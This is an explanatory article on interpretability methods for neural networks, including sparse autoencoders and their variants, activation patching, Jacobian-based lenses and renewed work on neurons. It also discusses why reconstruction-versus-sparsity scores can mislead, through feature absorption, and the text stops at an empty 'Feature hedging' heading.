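# Why interpretability techniques become obsolete quickly and how progress is measured

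## How dictionary learning and circuit analysis work

Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside neural networks, the trained systems behind chatbots, image classifiers and most other current AI. Developers choose a training procedure, which adjusts millions or billions of numerical parameters until the network does its task well. They do not write the network's behaviour by hand. Researchers can inspect the resulting arithmetic, but it is hard to work out what it accomplishes. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* explains that researchers can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and try any input.

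Methods for interpreting neural networks have come and gone quickly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes how researchers moved from inspecting single neurons by hand, to training classifiers on a network's internal states, to the two families of methods that dominate recent work, dictionary learning and circuit analysis. Dictionary learning breaks the internal state into parts that a person can hopefully understand. Circuit analysis traces how parts work together to produce a behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) distinguishes two broad approaches. Researchers can start from concepts that the network might use and look for components that match them, or they can reverse-engineer the network by decomposing it, describing what each component does, and then testing the descriptions. Disputes about progress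 are mostly about the testing, but they are hard to follow without knowing how the decomposition works.

### Activations and neurons

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) notes that one version of Meta's Llama model splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation.

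Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each token separately. Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream, which starts as the original token vector. The model converts the final vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores set the probabilities for the next token.

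A neuron is one coordinate of the vector inside an MLP. Interpreting a network by recording what each neuron responds to sometimes works, but often fails badly. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to web servers) and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. A network can also represent a property that has no neuron of its own. In the same small model, the neuron whose activity best tracked Arabic script responded to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic was only a small part of that mixture.

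### Superposition

The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French". On this account, each feature has its own direction in activation space, meaning a fixed pattern across many neurons, and the directions overlap. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses the pigeonhole principle to argue that some features must share neurons if features outnumber neurons.

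*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a small example to show how a layer with two dimensions can represent three features. Each feature has an arrow of length 1 in the plane, and the arrows are 120 degrees apart. To represent feature 1 at strength 2, the network sets its activation to twice the first arrow. It can then recover the strengths by taking the dot product of the activation with each arrow, which measures how far the activation points in that arrow's direction. Any two of the arrows have a dot product of −1/2, so the results are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU, a common function that sets negative numbers to zero, turns these into 2, 0 and 0, which are exactly the original strengths.

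Features interfere with each other when they occur together. If features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, the readings are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so both features look half as strong as they are. If all three are present at equal strength, the arrows cancel, and the activation is the same as for an input with no features. The scheme therefore works well only when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Many properties of text are sparse. For example, Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens for the model that Bricken and colleagues studied. Interference is also much easier to limit in larger spaces than in a plane, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

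Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can produce such arrangements. They trained a tiny network to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

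Whether large language models do the same is less certain, and Elhage and colleagues themselves thought it very unclear what would carry over. Polysemantic neurons can have causes other than superposition. If two features lie at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features, even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Bricken and colleagues consider one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. Reserving the neuron for a single feature gives an average prediction loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82, while sharing it between two features gives ln 2, about 0.69. Training would therefore favour the polysemantic neuron even without superposition. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, so the methods built on it rest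 on an assumption.

### Sparse autoencoders

Dictionary learning is meant to undo superposition by finding a large set of directions, the dictionary, such that each activation is approximately a sum of a few of them. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on the activations of a larger one whose parameters stay fixed. Bricken and colleagues applied SAEs to a one-layer language model, and Huben, Cunningham and colleagues developed the same idea in parallel in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2024).

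An SAE processes an activation x in two stages. The encoder computes a list of latents f, usually many more than x has dimensions:

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + a)

Each row of the matrix E works as a template for one latent. The better the activation matches the template, the higher the latent's value, and the learned offsets in a set how good a match must be before the value rises above zero. For any given input most latents should be exactly zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the few that remain:

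x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here d₁, d₂ and so on are the dictionary directions, each of length 1, and b is a constant vector. Training adjusts E, a, b and the directions to make the following loss small, averaged over a great many activations (8 billion, for Bricken and colleagues):

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is an L1 sparsity penalty, and λ sets how much accuracy to give up for sparsity.

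The penalty determines which dictionary is favoured. The three arrows in the plane could form one dictionary, and four directions along the axes (left, right, up and down) could form another. Both can reconstruct any single-feature activation perfectly. But an arrow that points between two axes needs two axis latents, with values of about 0.5 and 0.87, for a penalty of 1.37λ. With the arrow's own latent, the penalty is only λ. Minimising the loss therefore favours the three arrows, as intended.

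Counting the active latents would measure sparsity more directly than the L1 penalty does, but the count does not change when a latent's value shifts slightly, so it provides no gradient for training. The L1 penalty does provide one, but it also pushes every value down, including those that should be high. Several later SAE variants were designed largely to fix this. The directions must also keep a fixed length, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking all the latents and lengthening all the directions to match, without making anything sparser.

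An SAE is trained without labels for what its latents should represent. After training, a person or another language model looks at the inputs on which a latent is most active and proposes a description. Bricken and colleagues obtained a dictionary of 4,096 latents from a layer of 512 neurons, some of which seemed to stand for DNA sequences, Hebrew text or legal language. Many papers call these units "features". Sharkey and colleagues note that "latent" is often preferred because "feature" has several meanings. The distinction is useful because a latent is part of the SAE and may not match a feature, which is supposed to be part of the model.

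A transcoder has the same structure as a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the output of a component, typically an MLP, from that component's input. Its latents therefore describe what the component computes rather than the activations at a single point in the model. A crosscoder reconstructs activations from several layers, or from several models, using one shared set of latents.

### Linear probes and steering

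When researchers already know which property interests them, they don't need to learn a dictionary. To build a linear probe for French, they collect activations from texts labelled as French or not French, then fit a vector w and an offset c so that w·x + c is positive when the activation x comes from a French text and negative otherwise. They often fit these with logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier.

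A probe that works shows that the information is present in the activation, but not that the model uses it. A probe that fails doesn't prove that the information is absent. In another example from Shi and colleagues, two rare features are stored in a single dimension, one as +1 and the other as −1. A ReLU readout recovers both almost perfectly because they seldom occur together, but no linear readout can account for more than half the variance of either.

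Steering tests whether a direction in a model's activations influences its output. Researchers replace the activation x with x + αv, where v is the direction and α is a strength, and observe how the output changes. The direction may come from the difference between average activations on two contrasting sets of texts, from a probe, or from an SAE's dictionary. Bricken and colleagues gave their model the numbers from 1 to 10, held the Arabic-script latent at the highest value they had observed, and found that the continuation changed in line with their description of the latent.

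An SAE never reconstructs an activation perfectly. If researchers edit the reconstruction and swap it in for the original activation, they also delete whatever the SAE failed to capture, and the measured effect mixes the two changes. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, give the remedy, which is to leave the original activation in place and add only the difference that the edit makes.

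### Circuits and activation patching

Features and latents describe what a network represents at one point in its computation. A circuit describes how the network gets from input to output. It is a subset of the network's parts and connections that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. The parts may be attention heads, MLPs, single neurons or SAE latents.

Take a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find the parts responsible, researchers use activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the procedure:

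1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one chosen activation with the saved one.
3. See how far the logits have moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
4. Repeat for every other activation of interest.

A large shift means the activation carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Lincroft and colleagues ran this kind of patch with the Eiffel Tower instead of the Louvre. They copied the layer 20 activation for the token "Tower" into the Colosseum prompt, and the model answered "Paris".

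The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. Both prompts above are English sentences about the location of a landmark, so patching between them will not reveal the parts that handle English or recognise a question about location. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead identify the parts that track language. Ablation, an older technique that sets activations to zero, is less precise because it disrupts all the information the activations carried.

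The direction of copying also affects which components an experiment finds. Heimersheim and Nanda explain this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit for "Prize". Suppose researchers start from the working run and copy in activations from a run on random words. Corrupting either the head or the neuron breaks the answer, so both are necessary. If they instead start from the random words and restore one working activation at a time, only the neuron brings "Prize" back, because restoring the head still leaves "Peace" missing. Anyone who ran only the restoring experiment would overlook the head. When a network has two redundant parts, either of which can do the job, the corrupting experiment can overlook them instead, because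 corrupting one changes nothing, while restoring either one works. A proposed circuit's faithfulness is how well it reproduces the full model's behaviour, and researchers calculate it in several ways.

### The missing answer key

The Nobel circuit is easy to check because its inventors know what is in it. Toy models of superposition are also easy to check, because their feature directions are parameters that anyone can look up. For a real language model, nobody has a list of the true features, or of the algorithms that connect them, to check a dictionary or circuit against.

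Researchers have not settled on what counts as a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. The first was any function of the input, but this would include an arbitrary mixture of "cat" and "car". The second was any property that humans understand, but this would exclude a chemical structure that a protein-folding model had learned before any chemist discovered it. They chose the third, without much conviction: properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. They admitted that this definition is slightly circular. Bricken and colleagues stayed agnostic on whether models are made of features in any deep sense or features are just a convenient description.

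Even if activations are sums of sparse features, the data may not determine which features. When feature directions overlap heavily, different combinations can add up to the same activation, so Barez and colleagues advise treating an SAE's latents as one valid approximation among several.

In most of machine learning, a researcher can tell whether a method works by computing its error on a test set. Bricken and colleagues spent some time looking for an equivalent number for SAEs and reported finding nothing satisfactory. They relied on several indirect signs instead: whether the latents made sense on inspection, how often they were active, how low the reconstruction error was, and how the method performed on toy models, which were the only models with known features.

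## What it means for a technique to become obsolete

With no answer key, researchers can seldom show that an interpretability technique gives wrong answers. They usually stop using it for some other reason, and people call a technique obsolete in at least five different situations:

- A newer variant outscores it on a measure that researchers already accept.
- A control experiment undermines the evidence for it. For instance, SAEs trained on a language model with random parameters can score much the same on common metrics as SAEs trained on the real model.
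- A simpler method makes it redundant. Linear probes often do as well as SAEs, or better, when researchers have labels for the property they want to detect.
- The models or questions it served become irrelevant. Much of the early work on circuits concerned InceptionV1, an image classifier, and most researchers now care more about language models.
- A research group abandons it, although it works as well as it ever did. Two researchers at the interpretability startup Goodfire describe a shift of this kind, from SAEs to the geometry of activations, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*.

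A technique can become obsolete because a newer one scores better, a control experiment undermines it, or researchers lose interest in it. None of these makes the claims based on it false. The latent for Arabic script that Bricken and colleagues found with an early SAE still tracks Arabic, even though newer SAEs have better scores. A damaging control comes closest to a refutation, but it only removes a reason to believe a claim, which may still be true. Researchers can also lose interest in a technique without any new evidence against it. A group may abandon a technique because it is out of fashion or because the group has a better use for its staff, and outsiders often can't tell which.

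### The succession of SAE variants

SAEs went through five notable redesigns in about a year and a half. All of them kept the basic structure of encoder, latents and decoder. The first four were meant to make reconstruction more accurate for a given L0, the average number of latents active on one input.

The first redesign addressed the way the L1 penalty shrinks latent values. If an activation contains a single feature at strength s, and the SAE has a latent with value f that points in exactly the right direction, the loss is (s − f)² + λf, where λ is the weight of the penalty. This loss is smallest when f = s − λ/2, so with λ = 1, a feature of strength 3 comes out as 2.5. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) splits the encoder into one part that determines which latents are active and another that sets their values. The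 penalty applies only to the first part, so it no longer shrinks the values.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) dropped the penalty in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Their TopK SAE keeps the k largest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero, so researchers can choose the sparsity in advance instead of searching for the λ that produces it. A month later, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced JumpReLU SAEs in *Jumping Ahead*, with a learned threshold for each latent. An ordinary ReLU latent can set readings below 1 to zero only by subtracting 1 from every reading, which turns a 3 into a 2. JumpReLU sets readings below the threshold to zero and leaves the 3 unchanged.

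TopK SAEs use the same number of latents for every token, however simple or complicated its context. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) applies the limit to a whole batch instead. With 1,000 inputs and k = 50, the SAE keeps the 50,000 largest values across the batch, so some inputs can use more latents than others. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch-wide limit, so the finished SAE is much like a JumpReLU SAE with one threshold for all its latents.

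The last redesign addressed the tendency of general latents to break up into narrower ones as dictionaries grow. A latent for words that start with "e" may not activate on "elephant" because a separate elephant latent already covers it. One fewer latent is active, so measured sparsity improves, but the "e" latent becomes less reliable. To prevent this, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained nested dictionaries in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. A small group of latents has to reconstruct the activation by itself, then a larger group that includes the first, and so on, so the general latents cannot leave gaps for the narrow ones to fill.

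| Variant | Date | Measure | Claimed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | October 2023 | How well people and language models could explain the units | Latents much easier to explain than neurons |
| Gated | April 2024 | Reconstruction at a given L0 | Similar accuracy to ReLU with about half as many active latents |
| TopK | June 2024 | Reconstruction at a given L0 | Better than ReLU |
| JumpReLU | July 2024 | Reconstruction at a given L0 | As good as Gated and TopK, or better |
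| BatchTopK | December 2024 | Reconstruction at a given L0 | Better than TopK, similar to JumpReLU |
| Matryoshka | March 2025 | Detecting and removing chosen concepts; fewer gaps in general latents | Better on these tests, slightly worse at reconstruction |

Each sparse autoencoder (SAE) design from Gated to BatchTopK outscored at least one predecessor on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction accuracy. Matryoshka SAEs did slightly worse on it, and the case for them depends on the argument that this trade-off was the wrong thing to optimise. Anyone who mainly needs accurate reconstructions has no reason to switch to them.

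### The Jacobian lens and its revisions

A lens translates an activation into words without a trained dictionary. The logit lens, from 2020, converts a middle-layer activation into token scores as if it were the model's final vector. This works only to the extent that middle layers represent things in the same directions as the last layer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) introduced a correction called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens.

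A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. If researchers nudge one coordinate of the activation h at layer ℓ, the coordinates of the model's final vector shift slightly, and the Jacobian lists how much each one shifts per unit of nudge. The J-lens averages this table over 1,000 prompts, over every token position t in them, and over every position t′ from t onwards:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

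readout = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

W is the matrix the model uses to turn final vectors into token scores, norm is the model's usual rescaling step, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The top words in the readout are those the activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later, in a typical context. The averaging matters because a Jacobian from one prompt would mix this general tendency with what the model is doing with the concept in that prompt.

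In a toy model with two coordinates, W maps the first to "cat" and the second to "Rome". A middle layer stores Rome in the first coordinate, and later layers copy it to the second at triple strength. For the activation (1, 0), the logit lens gives "cat". The Jacobian turns (1, 0) into (1, 3), so the J-lens gives "Rome".

The readouts can include words that the model never writes. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, "halfway" and "done" appeared in the readout, although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. But in roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts were mostly noise.

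The R-lens was an attempt to improve the J-lens on those early layers. Computing a Jacobian means working backwards through the network, and *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* suggests that errors may build up along the way. The R-lens changes the rules for this backward calculation but not the model's output. One rule concerns SiLU, a function in the MLPs of many recent models. SiLU multiplies its input z by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on z. At z = −2 the factor is about 0.12, but the function's slope is about −0.09, so an ordinary gradient has the opposite sign. The R-lens treats the factor as a constant and uses 0.12. It also holds the model's rescaling factor constant. Where two branches of an MLP multiply each other, it gives each branch half the credit, because ordinary gradients count the product twice.

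The R-lens developers compared the two lenses on five kinds of prompt, modelled on the tests in the original paper. In each, the model presumably has to represent a word that the prompt does not contain, such as "Mars" for "The color of the planet fourth from the Sun is" or "restaurant" for the misspelling "resturant". The other prompts were foreign-language questions, passages that evoke an unnamed concept, and half-finished rhyming couplets. Each lens's score was the share of cases in which the word was among the top ten in its readout, averaged over layers. The R-lens had no advantage on the smallest models, but it scored higher on all the others, and its lead grew with model size. When the lenses were applied to the word "sushi" in a question about the capital of the country it comes from, "Japan" appeared at layer 2 with the R-lens and at layer 14 with the J-lens.

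The developers also tested whether the models used these directions. They removed the direction for the intermediate word from the activations on 30 two-step questions. On nearly all models, removing the R-lens direction reduced accuracy much more than removing the J-lens direction. This is better evidence than the word rankings, since a readout could look sensible but be unrelated to the answer.

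The R-lens outscored the J-lens and also undermined part of what the J-lens had seemed to show about models. Gurnee and colleagues had treated the late appearance of coherent content as one sign that language models have a "global workspace", a limited set of representations that many processes share. If a different backward pass finds "Japan" at layer 2, some of that delay came from the J-lens itself, at least in the open models used to test the R-lens.

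Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) presented a third version, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates* in October. The J-lens gives every token position equal weight, including those with very noisy gradients. The J++ lens sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster, and combines the Jacobians with learned weights, which mostly serve to discard the bad clusters. It also adopts the R-lens's backward rules and filters spurious words out of the readout. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that it reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either predecessor, but ask readers to treat the work like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

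The J-lens may be redundant on some models. *J-lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that the older logit lens did better than the J-lens on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. But that test fitted the J-lens on only 30 to 150 sequences, so the cause could be the small model or the small amount of data. Gurnee and colleagues say their qualitative results hold up when they vary the number of contexts, which makes the amount of data a somewhat less likely cause. The lenses in one public collection, *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, were fitted on even less data, only 25 prompts each. Two groups that report scores for "the J-lens" may be using lenses of quite different quality. By late November there were enough variants that mischief (2026) drew a family tree of them in *the logit lens zoo* and pointed readers to WorkspaceBench, a benchmark for comparing them.

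### The renewed case for neurons

By 2023 the evidence against interpreting single neurons looked strong. Bricken and colleagues had rated the interpretability of neurons in their small language model on a scale up to 14, and the median score was 0. An OpenAI project the same year could explain about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata, reports both figures and argues against the conclusion most people drew from them. Cammarata, now at Goodfire, started the OpenAI project and had earlier helped build the case for superposition.

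The essay retracts an interpretation of a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in InceptionV1 in 2019. In that circuit, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing "car" in a combination of neurons for later layers to read out. Cammarata now reports that nothing in the later layers reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

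The essay also blames InceptionV1 itself. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were when Cammarata trained a version with later architectural improvements, at the same size and on the same data. On this account, most neurons that still respond to a mixture of things came to do so by branching from one thing to another during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata warns that these shares depend on how weak an activation must be to be ignored and on what counts as one job.

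The essay quickly became fashionable. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work while OpenAI and Goodfire discussed a possible acquisition or partnership. But according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford thought the essay was little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Hilton's objection is compatible with most of the essay, since a network could consist of readable parts that almost nobody has read yet.

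More systematic evidence followed in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied a Qwen model with a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through a few of many alternative MLPs. When they set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those MLPs to zero, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They then had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons and gave the descriptions to another model. Using a neuron's description, this model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text seldom resembles a neuron's subject. In a harder test, they used the descriptions to guess, token by token, a neuron's strong activations. Replacing the neuron with these guesses undid 73% of the repairable damage from removing it.

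These results don't directly contradict the old ones, because they answer a different question. Earlier work mostly asked whether the inputs that activate a neuron have anything in common. Tigges and colleagues ask what the neuron does for the rest of the network. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) give an example where the two answers differ widely. A neuron in one of Meta's Llama models responds to prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to prompts about the Gospel of John. Judged by its inputs, the neuron looks polysemantic, but in both cases it pushes the model towards "John". Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to read what neurons contribute, and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

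Researchers stopped using neurons largely because the evidence seemed to show that nobody could interpret them. They are returning to neurons because they have undermined some of that evidence and have better tools for interpreting outputs. InceptionV1's messy late layers also matter less now that newer architectures avoid the problem. This doesn't make SAEs redundant yet. Neurons would first have to do the same jobs as well as SAEs do and be practical to use.

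*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measures how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in prediction loss within 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest version to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in all four families of conventional models that inneratom-ai tested, though in one of them only by a factor of 1.4. Even if every neuron has one clear job, a person can't read an explanation with 286,000 parts for a single token. The post leaves Cammarata's 90% figure for a later study.

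Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that well-trained language models pack extra features into the residual stream, where the pressure to compress is much greater, but not into MLP neurons, because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If that is right, SAEs trained on MLP neurons, like the one Bricken and colleagues built, were addressing a problem that those neurons don't have, though superposition in the residual stream would still give SAEs a problem to solve.

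## Reconstruction error and sparsity as measures of progress

Most SAE designs competed on reconstruction accuracy at a given L0. This measure is the closest thing SAEs have to a test-set error, since researchers can compute it for any model without labels or human judges, but an SAE can score well on it with the wrong latents.

### How researchers calculate the scores

The mean squared error (MSE) is the first term of the SAE training loss, averaged over many activations:

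MSE = average of ‖x − x̂‖²

Its size depends on the model and the layer, because some layers have much longer activation vectors than others. Gao and colleagues therefore divide it by the error that comes from always guessing the mean activation, x̄. Subtracting the result from 1 gives the explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 200 and the SAE gives 50, the explained variance is 0.75. L0 is the average count of latents with fᵢ > 0, so it needs no such scaling.

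MSE and explained variance take no account of what the model does with an activation. An SAE could rebuild the largest components well and miss a small one that determines the next word. To check for this, researchers run the model with x̂ in place of x at one layer and measure its prediction loss, which is the average of −ln(probability the model gave to the correct next token). They usually report the result as loss recovered:

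loss recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L_model) / (L_zero − L_model)

L_model is the model's normal loss, L_SAE is its loss when the SAE's reconstructions replace the activations at one layer, and L_zero is its loss when zeros replace those activations. A perfect SAE scores 100%, and an SAE that always outputs zero scores 0%.

### What 95% loss recovered means

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues give the figures for a worked example in the conference version of their Gated SAE paper. Gemma-7B, one of Google's open models, has a normal loss of 2.54. Setting the residual stream at layer 20 to zero raises it to 19.59. With an SAE that recovers 95% of the loss, the model would therefore have a loss of

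2.54 + 0.05 × (19.59 − 2.54) = 3.39

Loss is on a logarithmic scale, so after an increase of 0.85 the model would typically assign the correct next token only about 43% of the probability it did before.

The score is high because the baseline is bad. Guessing uniformly among Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens would give a loss of about 12.5, so a model with its residual stream set to zero does far worse than random guessing, and even a poor reconstruction recovers most of the difference. Setting only the MLP output at layer 20 to zero raises the loss by 0.15. A residual-stream SAE that did as much damage as removing that MLP would still score 99.1%. For an SAE trained on the MLP output, a score of 95% means the loss rises by only 0.007, less than a hundredth of the rise at the same score for the residual stream.

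Gao and colleagues suggest training compute as a more meaningful unit. They trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, and its loss recovered was 98.2%. Training a model from scratch to the same loss as GPT-4 with the SAE inserted would take 10% of the compute used to train GPT-4. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* lists this gap among the method's limitations.

The compute comparison requires data that outside researchers seldom have, on how loss falls as developers train larger models of the same family. Rajamanoharan and colleagues recommend simpler fixes, such as replacing activations with their mean instead of zero, or just reporting the increase in loss. These fixes wouldn't change the ranking of SAEs trained at the same place in the same model, because they only shift and stretch the scale. Loss recovered misleads people who read it as an absolute grade or compare scores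 from different parts of a model, but it is much less misleading for comparing two SAE designs.

### The error-against-sparsity frontier

An SAE can almost always lower its error by using more latents, so neither error nor L0 is very informative alone. To compare two designs, researchers train several SAEs of each kind with different values of λ or k, and plot error against L0. The curve through a design's best results is its frontier. Suppose design A explains 70% of the variance at an L0 of 50 and 80% at an L0 of 100, while design B explains 80% and 87% at the same L0 values. B is more accurate at both levels of sparsity, and it matches A's best result with half as many active latents. Papers call this a Pareto improvement, meaning a gain on one measure without a loss on the other.

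Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared Gated SAEs with ordinary SAEs on MLP outputs, attention outputs and residual streams in several models. Gated SAEs take up to 50% more compute to train, so the researchers gave the ordinary SAEs dictionaries that were 50% larger. The Gated SAEs still had a better trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity at nearly every site. The researchers also had people rate 342 latents, mostly without knowing which kind of SAE each came from. The Gated latents were slightly easier to interpret on average, but the difference could have been due to chance. The study was small and could have missed a modest benefit, but the large improvement in the trade-off did not come with an equally clear improvement in interpretability.

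Dictionary size also has to match for a fair comparison, since an SAE with more latents has more to choose from on each input. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an SAE with unlimited latents has one for every possible activation, and so reconstructs everything perfectly with an L0 of 1. No SAE could beat its frontier, but its dictionary would just be a list of activations and would reveal no structure in them.

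### The argument for the measure

No one would build that SAE in practice, and researchers had a reason to think that realistic SAEs with better scores would have better latents:

1. Each activation is a sum of a few features.
2. The most accurate sparse reconstruction uses those same features.
3. So, at equal sparsity, a dictionary with a lower error is closer to the true features.

The first premise comes from the superposition hypothesis, which may not account for everything in an activation. As Gao and colleagues enlarged their SAEs, the reconstruction error fell, but a curve that levelled off above zero fitted the data much better than one that approached zero. They suggest that activations may also contain noise or other kinds of structure that sparse features cannot capture.

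Even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows only if error falls steadily as a dictionary approaches the true features. The second premise concerns the best possible dictionary, but researchers compare imperfect ones. Without this further assumption, the dictionary with the lower error may not be the one closer to the true features.

The second premise holds in simple cases. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained a small SAE on artificial activations built from four features. The SAE recovered all four when the features occurred independently, but not when the researchers made one feature occur only in the presence of another.

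### Feature absorption

Let s be the feature "starts with S" and t the feature "is the word 'short'". Every instance of "short" starts with S, so t never occurs without s. Each feature has a direction of length 1, and the two directions are at right angles. Among 100 tokens, two are "short", with activation s + t. Eight are other words that start with S, such as "sun", with activation s. The remaining 90 have neither feature.

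The correct dictionary has the directions s and t. A rival dictionary has s and a direction halfway between s and t. The encoder template for the rival dictionary's first latent is s − t, which outputs 1 on "sun" and 0 on "short".

| | Correct dictionary | Rival dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Directions | s and t | s and (s + t)/√2 |
| Active on "sun" | Latent 1 | Latent 1 |
| Active on "short" | Latents 1 and 2 | Latent 2 only |
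| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Active latents over 100 tokens | 8 + 2 × 2 = 12 | 8 + 2 = 10 |
| L1 penalty over 100 tokens | 12λ | (8 + 2 × 1.41)λ ≈ 10.8λ |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly, but the rival is sparser, so training favours it and a frontier plot ranks it higher. This produces the gaps that Matryoshka SAEs try to prevent. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues call the effect feature absorption, because the narrow latent has absorbed part of the general feature. They prove that absorption makes the dictionary sparser however often the features occur. If a share p of inputs has both features and a share q has only the general one, the average number of active latents falls from 2p + q to p + q. Fixing the number of active latents in advance doesn't remove the incentive, since a TopK SAE can use the freed latent to reduce error elsewhere.

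The latent for a general feature can weaken even when the narrow feature doesn't always imply the general one. In another of their toy tests, the narrow feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, and the general feature's latent still dropped from 1.00 to 0.67 when both were present.

The "short" example comes from an SAE in Google DeepMind's open collection for its Gemma 2 models. Latent 6510 is active on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short", where latent 1085 is active instead. Latent 1085's direction has a "starts with S" component only about a fifth as large as latent 6510's, but latent 1085 is active about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. Setting latent 1085 to zero greatly weakened the model's preference for S as the word's first letter. Setting it to zero had little effect after the researchers had removed the "starts with S" component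 from its direction. The model was therefore using information about the letter S from a latent that a person would label "short".

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in SAEs with lower L0 or larger dictionaries. Larger dictionaries usually lower reconstruction error, so changes that improve an SAE's scores can make its general latents less reliable. *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, describes a latent that is active on 95% of words starting with S and misses an arbitrary 5%. A researcher who inspects only the inputs that activate this latent most strongly would see nothing wrong. Such gaps matter most if someone uses a latent to flag behaviour such as deception.

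### Feature hedging

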